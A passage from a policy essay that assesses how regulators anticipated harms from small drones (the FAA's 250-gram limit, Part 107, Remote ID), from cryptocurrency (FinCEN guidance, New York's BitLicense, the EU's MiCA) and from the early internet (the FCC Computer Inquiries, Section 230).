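Stockwell and Schulman also changed all the inputs at once, and their most optimistic and most pessimistic answers differed by a factor of 100 billion. The number of people below the drone matters most, and how often drones crash depends more on the pilot than on the machine. Weight affects the answer mainly through the chance that a hit is fatal, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. By this formula, the safest policy is to control where people fly and how well they are trained.

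The calculation also could not have determined the 250-gram threshold, because the task force had no fixed standard to compare the result with. The result, 4.7 per 100 million flight hours, lies between the two benchmarks it gave, about 0.1 for airlines and about 5,000 for private flying. Nearly every drone under 55 pounds would meet the private-flying standard. Even a drone that covered a whole square metre and killed everyone it hit would come to 780. The 250-gram drone, however, fails the airline standard. The members settled on the weight when they chose 80 joules. Some of them asked why drones should have to be safer than private aircraft.

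### The source of the 80 joules

Stockwell and Schulman traced the link between energy and death back to a 1968 computer model of casualties in a nuclear war. The task force had taken the link from a 2012 report by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which had taken it from a British study of debris from accidental explosions. That study relied on American military reports that went back to the 1968 model. The model's designers had data only on objects lighter than 10 grams and extrapolated to objects of up to about 50 kilograms. They also assumed that hospitals would no longer exist, so they counted one superficial wound in ten as fatal.

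Correcting the other assumptions would raise the limit too. The assumed drag coefficient of 0.3 suits a sports car, but a coefficient of 1 is more plausible for a drone with four arms and propellers. With that coefficient, 80 joules corresponds to about 450 grams. Assuming a slightly larger drone as well raises the limit to 550 grams. If a tumbling drone transfers only a third of its energy, the limit rises to about a kilogram. Stockwell and Schulman conclude that a sensible limit would be around 2 kilograms.

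Both of them worked for DJI, a Chinese drone manufacturer that had sat on the task force and would gain from a higher limit. Some of their evidence is also weaker than it looks. They point out that police bean-bag rounds carry 160 joules or more, and that an American review of such weapons recorded 8 deaths among 782 injuries. But police are trained to aim these rounds at the body, and the 30 per cent figure is for blows to the head. Their history of the 80-joule figure still undermines it, because it shows that each report relied on the one before it without testing the number.

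The task force knew that the calculation was weak. Several members said they had not had time to check it, and some asked for periodic review as data came in. The task force also left out collisions with aircraft, because nobody had data on what a drone does to an engine or a rotor, so the limit did not address the harm pilots feared most. Some members argued that the FAA should use birds as a guide, since 25 years of records showed that small and medium birds very rarely cause fatal crashes. In 2017 a group of universities working for the FAA found that a drone does more damage to an airliner than a bird of the same weight, because the drone's motors and battery are hard.

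All the members agreed that the FAA should use 250 grams only for registration, unless safety concerns required otherwise. But within months another FAA committee adopted it as the weight limit for the lowest category of flights over people, according to the law firm Wiley's *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released*. European regulators put it in a draft of their own rules that summer, and officials in Canada and Russia also took it up. Legislators and officials find a single number easy to copy, and few of them read its caveats.

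Manufacturers also responded to the limit. In 2019 DJI introduced a camera drone that weighed 249 grams. By the FAA's estimate, Americans had about 1.4 million drones of 250 grams or less in 2023 and 885,000 in 2025, so a large part of the hobby fleet is now exempt from registration. If lighter drones are safer, the limit has done some good by encouraging companies to build them.

### From exemptions to Part 107

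In a 2012 statute, Congress ordered the FAA to open American airspace safely to civil drones by September 2015. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2014 that the agency had completed 9 of the statute's 17 drone provisions, most of them late, and would miss the deadline. Among other things, the FAA lacked certification standards for drones, adequate training for air traffic controllers and a good way to collect safety data.

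In the meantime, businesses needed individual exemptions. The FAA granted the first to film companies in September 2014 and had granted more than 5,000 by the summer of 2016. Operators generally had to employ someone with a conventional pilot's certificate, even to photograph a house with a one-kilogram drone. The agency learned something about commercial flying from the exemptions, but handling them took up the time of staff who were also supposed to be writing the general rule.

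The FAA finished that rule, Part 107, in June 2016, nine months after the deadline. A commercial pilot had to pass a written test, fly in daylight below 400 feet, keep the drone in sight and stay away from people not involved in the flight. The drone did not need the certification that the agency requires of aircraft. The rule matched the known risks well, because its restrictions on where and how people fly address the factors that matter most in the task force's formula.

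Part 107 also let the FAA waive most of these restrictions for operators who could show that a flight would be safe. The agency used the requests as evidence of what businesses wanted to do. By the end of 2021 it had approved more than 4,000 waivers, about nine in ten of them for night flights. A rule that took effect in April 2021 allowed routine night flights and some flights over people. The FAA (2021) sorted drones for flights over people mainly by the injury they could cause. The lowest category is for drones of up to 0.55 pounds, a limit that the task force had wanted the agency to use only for registration.

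### Registration and Remote ID

In 2017 a court ruled against requiring hobbyists to register their drones, but Congress restored the requirement that December. The next year Congress repealed the clause that had protected model aircraft from new rules and required hobbyists to take a safety test. The FAA did not launch the test until June 2021. By the end of 2025, hobbyists had earned 1.25 million certificates.

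Owners must renew their registration every three years, and most do not. During 2021 the FAA had an average of about 825,000 expired hobby registrations on record, compared with roughly 127,000 that owners had renewed on time or late. Some of the expired entries were duplicates, but many owners had probably lost interest or did not know about the rule. At the end of 2025 about 323,000 hobbyists were registered, out of 1.66 million who had ever registered.

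Police can use a drone's registration number only if they have the drone. In January 2021 the FAA published the Remote ID rule, which requires a drone to broadcast its identity and position, and the position of its controller or take-off point, while it flies. Owners can comply by buying a drone with this built in, attaching a transmitter to an older one, or flying only at approved sites. Manufacturers had until September 2022 to comply, and pilots until September 2023, but transmitters were scarce and the agency did not fully enforce the rule until March 2024. The appeals court that had thrown out hobby registration upheld Remote ID in 2022.

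Remote ID applies to every drone that must be registered, so the 250-gram limit now also determines which hobby drones must broadcast their identity. A person planning a crime can choose a lighter drone or disable the signal. Signals from drones that complied were also of little use to police at first. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that local police knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them an easy way to look up a drone's owner.

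### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Delivery companies and firms that inspect pipelines want to fly drones for miles without anyone watching them. After night flying, this was one of the most common reasons for seeking a waiver, making up about 14 per cent of requests by the end of 2021. Badgi wrote in *Beyond Line of Sight* (August 2026) that routine flights of this kind could transform emergency response, inspection and freight if the FAA gets the safety design right.

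In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule, known as Part 108, and 16 months after the proposal to finish it. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late, so the final rule was due by 7 December 2026. The White House has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 8 December that the FAA had missed the second deadline too and that the review was still going on.

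The dispute is mainly about whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way. Under the proposal, the crew of an aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone. Ryan's earlier *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) lists exceptions for aircraft near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever its equipment. That is safer if it is technically possible, since a pilot cannot easily yield to a drone too small to see. But drones that could reliably spot any small aircraft would cost more, and the drone industry's trade body is pressing for the rule to be published so that companies can plan.

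The FAA reopened public comment on this question in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and other aircraft. The FAA was still deciding how to prevent collisions ten years after the task force had urged it to speed up its research on them.

### Recorded harms

Collisions between drones and aircraft have been rare. In September 2017 a hobbyist flying a drone well out of his sight hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York. The helicopter landed safely with minor damage. The hobbyist did not know about the collision until investigators called, having traced him from a piece of the drone with the manufacturer's help. Hobbyists did not have to register at the time. In January 2025 a drone whose pilot had lost sight of it punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting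 aircraft during the Los Angeles fires, putting the aircraft out of service for several days.

Near misses are much more common in the records, which are poor. The FAA was receiving about 100 reports of drones a month in late 2015, and it later gave a similar public figure, more than 100 a month near airports, although the number of drones had multiplied. Many of these reports may be mistaken, since a pilot at high speed has only a second or two to tell a drone from a bird or a balloon. In December 2018 reported sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day, and police never found who was responsible.

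Drones have seriously injured few people on the ground. Stockwell and Schulman knew of no deaths anywhere from popular small drones by late 2016, after what they estimated were tens of millions of flight hours. That record is consistent with the task force's estimate of 4.7 deaths per 100 million hours, but also with a much lower one. At the task force's rate, 30 million hours would produce about 1.4 deaths on average, and no deaths about a quarter of the time. The FAA's 2025 survey suggests that registered hobbyists fly roughly 4.3 million hours a year, which implies about one death every five years at the same rate. Checking such a low rate would take decades, and the task force's inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten without anybody noticing.

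Deliberate misuse has grown more than accidents have. Smugglers use drones to drop drugs and phones into prisons, and armies now use cheap drones as weapons. The task force did not try to estimate this harm, and a registration system does little to prevent it because smugglers do not register their drones.

### Verdict on the four tests

Drones spread quickly and sometimes hit aircraft, as forecast. The FAA's early numerical forecasts were badly wrong, some too high and others too low, and its one-year forecasts became accurate only after registration began. Injuries have been rare so far. The restrictions on flying over people and beyond the operator's sight probably helped, though nobody has measured how much.

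The FAA's ability to act came late at nearly every stage. Congress gave the agency more than three years' notice, but it still missed the 2015 deadline. It began registering hobbyists before it had the power to do so, and it could not fully enforce Remote ID until more than eight years after the task force met.

Part 107 has worked well over time because the FAA could grant waivers, learn from them and change the rule. The requirement to keep drones in sight is now out of date for some commercial uses, and its replacement is overdue. The 250-gram limit has not changed since 2015, although task force members asked for regular reviews, and it is now used for purposes they said it was unsuitable for.

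Commercial operators gained most, since Part 107 gave them a cheap and legal way to work. The public got sensible flying restrictions and an identification system that the police could barely use at first. Hobbyists bore the small cost of registering. Manufacturers found a profitable market for drones just under the weight limit. If the FAA keeps the right-of-way proposal, Part 108 would shift some of the burden of avoiding collisions from drone companies to private pilots.

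## Cryptocurrency under old law, a new licence and a new statute

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose ownership records are kept on a shared network of computers, and usually no bank or government issues or backs it. Bitcoin, the first, appeared in 2009. Most people buy coins from an exchange, a company that trades them for ordinary money and often stores them for its customers. Officials worried about bitcoin could start with a few dozen exchanges, whereas the FAA had to reach hundreds of thousands of drone owners.

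The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering unit, applied existing law to cryptocurrency. New York State created a new licence for it. The European Union passed a new statute, largely because of a coin that Facebook announced but never launched. They acted on different forecasts. FinCEN was concerned about crime, New York about crime and customers' losses, and the EU about control over money.

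### FinCEN applies an old law

In April 2012 the FBI forecast that criminals would keep using bitcoin to move and steal money, and that criminal use would spread if the currency became more stable and popular. The FBI did not quantify the harm. The forecast partly described existing crime, since customers were already buying drugs with bitcoin on the website Silk Road.

FinCEN issued its guidance on 18 March 2013, in response to questions from banks, police and regulators. Federal rules, which the agency had revised in July 2011, define money transmission as accepting "currency, funds, or other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and sending it to another person or place. FinCEN (2013) reasoned that bitcoin substitutes for currency, so a business that accepts bitcoins and passes them on is a money transmitter. Somebody who obtains coins only to buy goods or services is a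 "user" and has no duties under the rules. An "exchanger", whose business is swapping coins for money or for other coins, is a money transmitter, as is an "administrator", who issues a virtual currency and can withdraw it from circulation. Bitcoin has no administrator, so in practice the duties fell on exchanges.

A money transmitter must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records, and report suspicious transactions and cash transactions above $10,000. Issuing the guidance took the government little more than staff time, because interpretive guidance needs no public comment and the registration system and forms already existed. Firms paid more, since most states license money transmitters separately and an exchange with customers across the country could need dozens of licences.

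The quick method produced at least one mistake. As written, the 2013 guidance treated anyone who created new bitcoins and sold them for dollars as a money transmitter, even a hobbyist. FinCEN corrected this in a ruling ten months later. It published longer guidance on newer kinds of business in 2019, and the 2013 document was still in effect in June 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026).

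The rule has also supported large penalties. FinCEN fined the exchange BTC-e $110 million in 2017. In 2023 Binance, the world's largest exchange, agreed to pay the agency $3.4 billion as part of a wider settlement, after failing to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions. The penalty suggests that the rule could reach even the largest exchange but did not work well, because Binance had grown to that size while ignoring it. FinCEN has only about 300 employees and relies on the tax authorities to examine money transmitters.

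The definition is hard to apply when no firm holds the coins, as with software that lets people trade coins or disguise their origin without handing them to anyone. In August 2025 a jury convicted a developer of one such service, Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The defence had argued that programmers who never control customers' coins transmit nothing.

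The guidance did not protect customers from an exchange losing their money, as Mt. Gox soon showed. This Tokyo company handled most of the world's bitcoin trading in 2013. American agents seized money from its accounts that May because it had not registered as a money transmitter, and it registered the next month. In February 2014 it collapsed, having lost track of about 850,000 bitcoins, then worth over $450 million. Registration gave FinCEN the names of the people who ran the exchange, but did not require anyone to check that it still held its customers' bitcoins.

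### New York's BitLicense

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, began an inquiry into virtual currency in 2013 under its first superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky. Davis Polk's *New York's Final "BitLicense" Rule* traces the regulation from a proposal in July 2014, through a second in February 2015, to the final rule that June. Mt. Gox failed between the start of the inquiry and the first proposal, so the licence was based partly on forecast harms and partly on one that had already happened.

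Anyone whose virtual currency business involved New York or a New York resident needed a licence. Licensees had to have a compliance officer and written policies against fraud, money laundering and cyberattacks (Morgan Lewis, *BitLicense New York issues licensing and regulatory framework for virtual currencies*, 2015). The regulation also covered capital, record-keeping and inspections, and firms needed the department's approval before making a material change to their business. Merchants and consumers who only spent or invested in coins did not need a licence, and neither did companies with a New York banking charter and the superintendent's approval.

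The custody rule turned out to matter most. A licensed firm must hold as many coins of each type as it owes its customers, and may not lend, sell or pledge them unless the customer tells it to.

Applying was expensive. The exchange Bitstamp said its application cost about $100,000, on top of a $5,000 fee. Greenberg Traurig's *New York State Releases Final BitLicense Regulation* noted that directors, executives and major shareholders had to supply background reports and fingerprints, and predicted that the amount of paperwork might deter smaller businesses. About 15 firms, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, stopped serving New Yorkers in the summer of 2015 rather than apply.

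The department then held firms up by processing applications slowly. Lawsky left to start a consultancy as the rule came out, and his successors took far longer than the 90 days the regulation generally allowed for deciding on a completed application. Coinbase, one of the largest American exchanges, got its licence in January 2017, about a year and a half after the rule took effect. Only four firms had licences by the end of 2017, though a few others had charters. The total of licences and charters reached 25 in June 2020, an average of one approval every ten weeks.

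The delay hurt start-ups more than existing firms. The 2014 proposal, as cryptonewz (2014) described it, treated existing firms as compliant from the time they applied until the department rejected them, and the final rule kept this provision. An established exchange could therefore keep trading for years while it waited for an answer, but a start-up founded in 2016 had to wait before it could serve its first New York customer. The provision was probably meant to avoid disruption, but the department's slow decisions made it an advantage for existing firms.

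In June 2020, on the fifth anniversary of the licence, the department invited new firms to operate under a conditional licence in partnership with an approved company. PayPal received the first that October, working with the licensed firm Paxos. The 2015 regulation had already allowed conditional licences. Funding for supervision came later, through a 2022 state law that required the department to charge licensed firms for the cost of regulating them, as it already charged banks and insurers. Cabral, Weed and Castañeda (2023) report in *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* that the department finalised the formulas for these charges in April 2023.

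### Whether New Yorkers lost less

Most of the major crypto failures came in 2022 and severely tested the licence. One involved Terra's stablecoin. Stablecoins are designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and Terra's relied on a promise that holders could always swap it for a dollar's worth of a sister coin, Luna. When holders rushed to do so, the system created so much Luna that it became nearly worthless, and both coins collapsed.

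| Failure | What went wrong | Position in New York | What customers got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, February 2014 | Exchange lost about 850,000 bitcoins and later found 200,000 | Licence did not yet exist | Part of their coins, starting in 2024 |
| Terra, May 2022 | Stablecoin and its sister coin lost about $40 billion in value | Issuer had no licence | Very little |
| Celsius, June 2022 | Lender that promised high interest froze withdrawals, owing customers about $4.7 billion | No licence, but thousands of New York customers | Part of their claims, starting in 2024 |
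| FTX, November 2022 | Exchange passed customers' money to its founder's trading firm, leaving about $8 billion missing | American arm did not accept New Yorkers | The dollar value of November 2022 plus interest, starting in 2025 |
| Gemini Earn, November 2022 | Gemini passed customers' coins to a lender, Genesis, which froze about $900 million | Gemini held a New York trust charter | Their coins, in 2024 |

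FTX, which had no New York licence, did what the state's custody rule forbids. Its American arm did not accept New York residents. Neither did the lender Voyager, and BlockFi did not offer them its interest accounts. Both firms, like FTX, went bankrupt in 2022. The licence may also have protected New Yorkers earlier. Hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoins from Bitfinex a year after it announced that it was leaving the state. Bitfinex cut every customer's balance by 36 per cent, though it made good the loss within a year.

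Japan provides some evidence that custody rules work. After the theft at Mt. Gox and another large one in 2018, Japanese law came to require exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. Customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their money starting in February 2023, while most other FTX customers waited about two more years.

Celsius, however, took New Yorkers' money without a licence, and the state's attorney general counted more than 26,000 of them among its customers. Bitfinex had announced that it was leaving New York, but in 2021 the attorney general found that it had continued to deal with New Yorkers and that its sister company, Tether, had misstated the reserves behind the biggest stablecoin. Her office relied on a 1921 anti-fraud law in these cases, so much of the policing in New York did not depend on the licence.

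Gemini is the most awkward case for the department, which had approved the firm. Gemini's Earn programme paid interest by lending customers' coins to Genesis. The custody rule allows lending at the customer's direction, and these customers had asked for it. In a 2023 lawsuit the attorney general alleged that the programme had defrauded more than 230,000 investors, including at least 29,000 New Yorkers. That is nearly 13 per cent of the total, about twice the state's share of the American population. Some of the excess may be because Gemini was a New York company, but the state also kept out most competitors, which concentrated its residents in the firms it let in. People may also take fewer precautions with a firm that advertises its regulator's approval.

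Gemini's customers fared better than most. In February 2024 the department got Gemini to promise to return at least $1.1 billion and fined it $37 million. Customers got their actual coins back after eighteen months, by which time bitcoin's price had roughly quadrupled. FTX's customers received what their coins had been worth at the bottom of the market. The licence gave the department a way to press Gemini, though the rising market and the Genesis bankruptcy also helped.

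New Yorkers probably lost less than other Americans to failed exchanges, mainly because they could not easily use FTX. How much less is unknown, because nobody appears to have compared losses by state. New Yorkers also lost access to Kraken, which never failed its customers. The custody rule could not protect anybody from the fall in coin prices, which cost ordinary investors a great deal in 2022 wherever they lived.

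### Libra and the European regulation

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a stablecoin whose value would follow a basket of major currencies. Facebook already had more than two billion users, so officials could imagine Libra spreading worldwide within a few years.

The Group of Seven large economies set up a working group, whose report came out that October. The G7 Working Group on Stablecoins' *Investigating the impact of global stablecoins* (2019) warned of risks to financial stability, to monetary policy and, in the extreme, to the international monetary system. A central bank influences spending by changing interest rates in its own currency, so its influence weakens if people hold their savings and wages in another one. According to Finextra's *Global stablecoins pose monetary sovereignty risk*, the group said this might happen fast because some projects could build on an existing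 large customer base. The group gave no probabilities but concluded, as NDTV reported, that "no global stablecoin project should begin operation" until its sponsors had dealt with the risks.

European governments wanted that position in law. When a draft of the European Commission's proposal leaked in September 2020, five countries issued a joint statement because their ministers thought the draft too weak to block Libra, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission gives assurance that its legislative proposal will address concerns*. The Commission published its proposal later that month, and it became law in 2023 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114*, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA).

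Legislators set out their forecast in the preamble. They conceded that crypto markets "do not at present pose a threat to financial stability", but thought it possible that the public would widely adopt stablecoins, which could create difficulties for payment systems and monetary policy.

MiCA divides stablecoins by what they track. An "e-money token" tracks a single official currency, and only a bank or a licensed electronic-money company may issue one. Holders can redeem it at face value at any time. An "asset-referenced token" tracks anything else, such as the basket that Facebook first proposed. Its issuer must hold a reserve worth at least as much as the coins in circulation, keep it beyond the reach of the issuer's creditors, and have it audited every six months. If the European Central Bank (ECB) objects on monetary policy grounds, national authorities must refuse to authorise the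 coin.

The limit on large coins works in stages.

1. Once the coins in issue are worth more than €100 million, the issuer must report every quarter on holders, reserves and payments.
2. Regulators estimate how many payments people make with the coin in a single currency area each day, and their total value. Trades between the coin and other cryptocurrencies mostly do not count.
3. If the quarterly averages exceed 1 million payments and €200 million a day, the issuer must stop issuing the coin.
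4. It then has 40 working days to submit a plan for bringing use back below the limit, and it may not issue more until use has fallen.

Libra would have exceeded this limit quickly. If 1 per cent of the euro area's 350 million people had each made one €60 payment a day, the coin would have reached 3.5 million payments worth €210 million a day. The limit also applies to coins that track a single foreign currency, such as the dollar, but not to those that track the euro.

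Read literally, the ban applies only to an issuer that passes both thresholds. The legislators had shoppers in mind, and a coin that companies used for 100,000 payments a day of €10,000 each would move €1 billion a day without triggering it.

### Stablecoins without Facebook

Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had pulled out of Libra by the end of 2019. The remaining partners switched to single-currency coins, renamed the project Diem and moved it to the United States. They gave up in January 2022, sixteen months before MiCA became law, and said that talks with American federal regulators had convinced them the project could not go ahead. Informal resistance from officials with existing powers therefore did more to stop Libra than the statute it inspired, though the prospect of European law may have added to the discouragement.

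Other stablecoins grew from about $5 billion in total at the end of 2019 to more than $300 billion by late 2025, nearly all of it in coins that track the dollar. The G7 had correctly forecast rapid growth, but most of this money served traders moving between cryptocurrencies, and little of it was spent on shopping. Ledger Insights reported that Tether transactions ran between $15 billion and $67 billion a day in one month, roughly 70 to 310 times the European limit. The vast majority were crypto trades, which did not count towards the limit. A year after the rules took effect, regulators had apparently authorised no asset-referenced tokens, the category designed for Libra.

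MiCA's ordinary licensing rules had a much larger effect than its limit. The stablecoin provisions applied from 30 June 2024. Circle, the American issuer of the second-largest stablecoin, obtained a licence in France, but Tether refused to apply. In January 2025 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told exchanges to withdraw unlicensed stablecoins, and Binance and others removed Tether for European customers. In its *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026), ESMA warned that any firm still serving EU customers without a licence after 1 July 2026 would be breaking the law. A week before that deadline, Euronews reported in *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026) that hundreds of firms might have to leave.

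Tether defended its refusal on grounds of safety, arguing that banks can fail. MiCA makes issuers keep at least 30 per cent of their reserves in bank deposits, and more for the largest coins. Circle had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank collapsed in March 2023, and its coin briefly fell below 90 cents. Tether had its own reasons to avoid European auditors, but its objection is valid on this point, because the requirement ties a coin's safety to the health of particular banks.

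MiCA would probably have kept Terra off the European market, since an unlicensed issuer with no proper reserve could not lawfully offer a coin tied to the dollar. It would have done less about Celsius, because legislators left crypto lending out of the regulation and asked for a report on whether to cover it later. Its effect on FTX customers would have depended on where they signed up. A licensed exchange must keep customers' coins separate from its own, but European residents may still approach an unlicensed exchange abroad on their own initiative.

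The worry about monetary control has continued since Libra in a different form. *Striking a balance* (2025), a paper from the Dutch Sustainable Finance Lab, reports that the ECB now fears the dominance of dollar stablecoins in Europe. The ECB has to reckon with the American government as their sponsor, since some politicians in Washington want stablecoins to strengthen the dollar as a reserve currency. A limit on a single issuer's daily payments is a weak defence against that dominance, because several dollar coins could each stay under it.

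### American law after the failures

The United States passed its own stablecoin statute, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025, three years after Terra collapsed. Issuers must back every coin with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, publish the contents of the reserve each month, and pay no interest to holders. If an issuer fails, coin holders have first claim on the reserve. Most large companies outside finance may issue a coin only if a committee of senior officials agrees unanimously, a rule apparently written in response to Libra. The act has no equivalent of Europe's limit on payments, because Congress wanted dollar stablecoins to spread.

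The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished its main rule under the act in October 2026. The rule takes effect on 18 January 2027, and separate rules on money laundering and sanctions will follow, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Until those rules are in place, FinCEN's 2013 interpretation remains the basis for much of what stablecoin firms must report.

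The act does not regulate exchanges or lenders, so it would not have prevented the failures of FTX or Celsius. A broader bill, the Clarity Act, would have divided the supervision of crypto trading between the two federal agencies that oversee securities and commodity futures. The House of Representatives passed it in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing it, short of the 60 votes needed, with all Democrats and four Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The Democrats then won Congress in November. The bill expires on 3 January 2027, according to Daodu's *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (2026). Two House Democrats have raised the possibility of a new version in 2027.

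More than twelve years after Mt. Gox, the United States still has no federal statute that makes crypto exchanges keep their customers' coins safe. FTX had lobbied for a federal law before it failed. A customer's protection depends on state law, the exchange's own promises, and what federal agencies can enforce under laws that predate bitcoin. In 2023, California passed a licensing law similar to New York's.

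### Verdict on the four tests

The forecast behind FinCEN's guidance was right that criminals would make growing use of cryptocurrency, but it gave no useful estimate of how much. The legal authority was in place while exchanges were still small, but there were too few staff to enforce it, as Binance's growth showed. The guidance has fitted most of the industry for thirteen years because it regulates the act of passing on value, whatever the technology, though it does not fit software that works without an intermediary. It helped the police and the Treasury, and it gave compliant exchanges a legal footing that made it easier to deal with banks. Customers got very little from it, and small firms had to pay for licences state by state.

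**The BitLicense.** New York correctly foresaw that firms would lose or misuse the coins in their care, and had one prominent example to learn from. The department wrote an elaborate rule before it had the staff to run it, and funding to supervise firms arrived seven years late. The custody requirement was still suitable in 2022 and is the best argument for the licence, but the loophole for lending left Gemini's customers without their money for eighteen months. The licence kept many New Yorkers away from FTX but also kept some away from sound exchanges, and it favoured firms that were already in business when it began.

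**MiCA.** Libra never started, so nobody can say whether it would have weakened central banks. The forecast that stablecoins would grow quickly was right, but their use in everyday payments has not yet threatened monetary control in Europe. The central bank got its powers before that could happen, but two years too late to help the victims of Terra. The limit on payments is a poor fit for coins that people mostly use for trading. The rules on reserves, redemption and licensing suit almost any stablecoin, and they have made holders of licensed coins safer. Banks, electronic-money companies and Circle gained a market with fewer rivals, while Europeans who preferred Tether had to go elsewhere.

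## The internet and the decision to hold back

American officials left most of the internet unregulated in the 1990s. They based this choice mainly on forecasts that online trade would grow fast if governments did not interfere, and that software and self-regulation would protect privacy and children better than rules could. They also made large exceptions. The telephone regulator had been restraining the companies that owned the wires since the 1960s, and the White House spent much of the 1990s trying to control encryption.

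### The Computer Inquiries

In November 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American telephone network, opened a public inquiry into the merging of computers and communications. Three years later, researchers linked the first four computers of the network that became the internet. Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau, recalled that his staff had "sensed enough ferment" to open a formal inquiry, according to History of Computer Communications.

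*The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) gives the agency's own account of the results. In 1971 the FCC decided not to regulate data processing, because many firms already sold it and others could easily enter the market. It was more worried that telephone companies, which owned the lines, could deny rival data services fair access or use their regulated telephone income to undercut rivals' prices. The FCC therefore required telephone companies to sell data services only through a separate affiliate and to treat that affiliate and its competitors alike.

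A second inquiry defined two kinds of service, and those definitions lasted. A "basic" service only moves information from one place to another, while an "enhanced" service also stores it, changes it or lets the customer interact with it. For example, a telephone call to a voicemail system is basic, but the voicemail is enhanced. The FCC regulated only basic services, and it classed internet access as enhanced. In the 1980s a third inquiry replaced the separate affiliates with accounting rules and other safeguards, but telephone companies still had to sell their lines to competing data services at published rates.

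Two other decisions mattered at least as much. AT&T, which then ran most of the network, forbade customers to attach any device it had not supplied. In 1968 the FCC struck down that ban after a complaint from Thomas Carter, who had invented a device for connecting two-way radios to telephones. The FCC later set technical standards under which anybody could sell equipment for the network, including modems. Then, in the early 1980s, it exempted enhanced services from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. Even at one cent a minute, an internet provider would have paid $18 a month in fees for a subscriber who spent an hour a day online, and providers in the late 1990s typically charged about $20 a month.

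By 1999 hundreds of providers offered unlimited dial-up access for less than that. The number of computers connected to the internet had risen from 1.3 million in 1993 to over 16 million in 1997. Jason Oxman, an FCC lawyer, suggests that the internet probably could not have developed without the agency's rules on equipment. Cheap personal computers, federal research money and the invention of the web also contributed. But it is clear enough how the rules helped, because AT&T had threatened customers with penalties for attaching Carter's device. Households were slower to go online in much of Europe, where telephone companies charged by the minute for local calls. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, concludes more modestly that the FCC did not invent the internet but certainly contributed to its success.

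Entrepreneurs on the early internet were free to act without permission partly because a regulator had taken away AT&T's power to refuse them. The early internet is nonetheless the favourite example of people who want innovators to have that freedom.

The line between basic and enhanced services was hard to maintain. The consultancy TFI complained in 1998 of "interminable proceedings" over it. Congress wrote much the same distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and in the 2000s the FCC used it to class high-speed internet access as an information service. As Public Knowledge, a campaign group, points out, this left internet access outside the old rules against discrimination. The distinction had once protected data services from the owners of the wires, but it now shielded those owners from the rules. The FCC reversed itself in 2015, 2017 and 2024, and in January 2025 a federal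 appeals court ruled that the statute did not allow the stricter treatment.

### The indecency ban and Section 230

Congress was less patient about online pornography. In summer 1995 *Time* magazine ran a cover story on "cyberporn", based on a Carnegie Mellon student's claim that 83.5 per cent of the images on certain internet discussion groups were pornographic. Critics soon showed that such images made up less than 0.5 per cent of internet traffic, but senators had already quoted the study. In February 1996 Congress made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online.

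The same law contained Section 230, which Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden had written as an alternative to censorship. They were reacting to two court rulings. In 1991 a court cleared the online service CompuServe over a defamatory post because the company did not check what people published. In 1995 another court held that CompuServe's rival Prodigy could be liable because it did screen its message boards. A company therefore took a bigger legal risk if it screened what its users posted.

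Section 230 limits the liability of online services in two ways. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of material that others provide, and a service is not liable for removing material in good faith. These protections do not cover federal crimes or intellectual property. Without Section 230, a website that received millions of posts would have had to check each one or risk being sued over any of them.

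Legislators predicted that companies would moderate more once it was safe to do so, and that as the technology improved, parents would gain increasing control over what their children saw. The Supreme Court relied on the second prediction when it struck down the indecency ban in June 1997, saying that effective filtering software would soon be widely available.

The first prediction was partly right, since large companies do remove a great deal, but the law does not require them to. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the immunity applied even after a company had been told about a harmful post. A Seattle man had sued America Online after someone put his telephone number on fake advertisements there for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing. The ruling left victims with little recourse against a company that ignored them. Filters exist, but many parents do not use them, and children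 now have internet access on their phones. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check their visitors' ages.

Congress has narrowed the immunity once, in 2018, for sites that help sex traffickers. The change also created a criminal offence, which prosecutors had used only once by 2021. Broader reform is stuck, according to Michael Frank of CSIS, because Democrats want changes that would make companies remove more content, while Republicans want changes that would make them remove less. This split developed after 2015, when more than 70 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country.

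### The Framework of 1997

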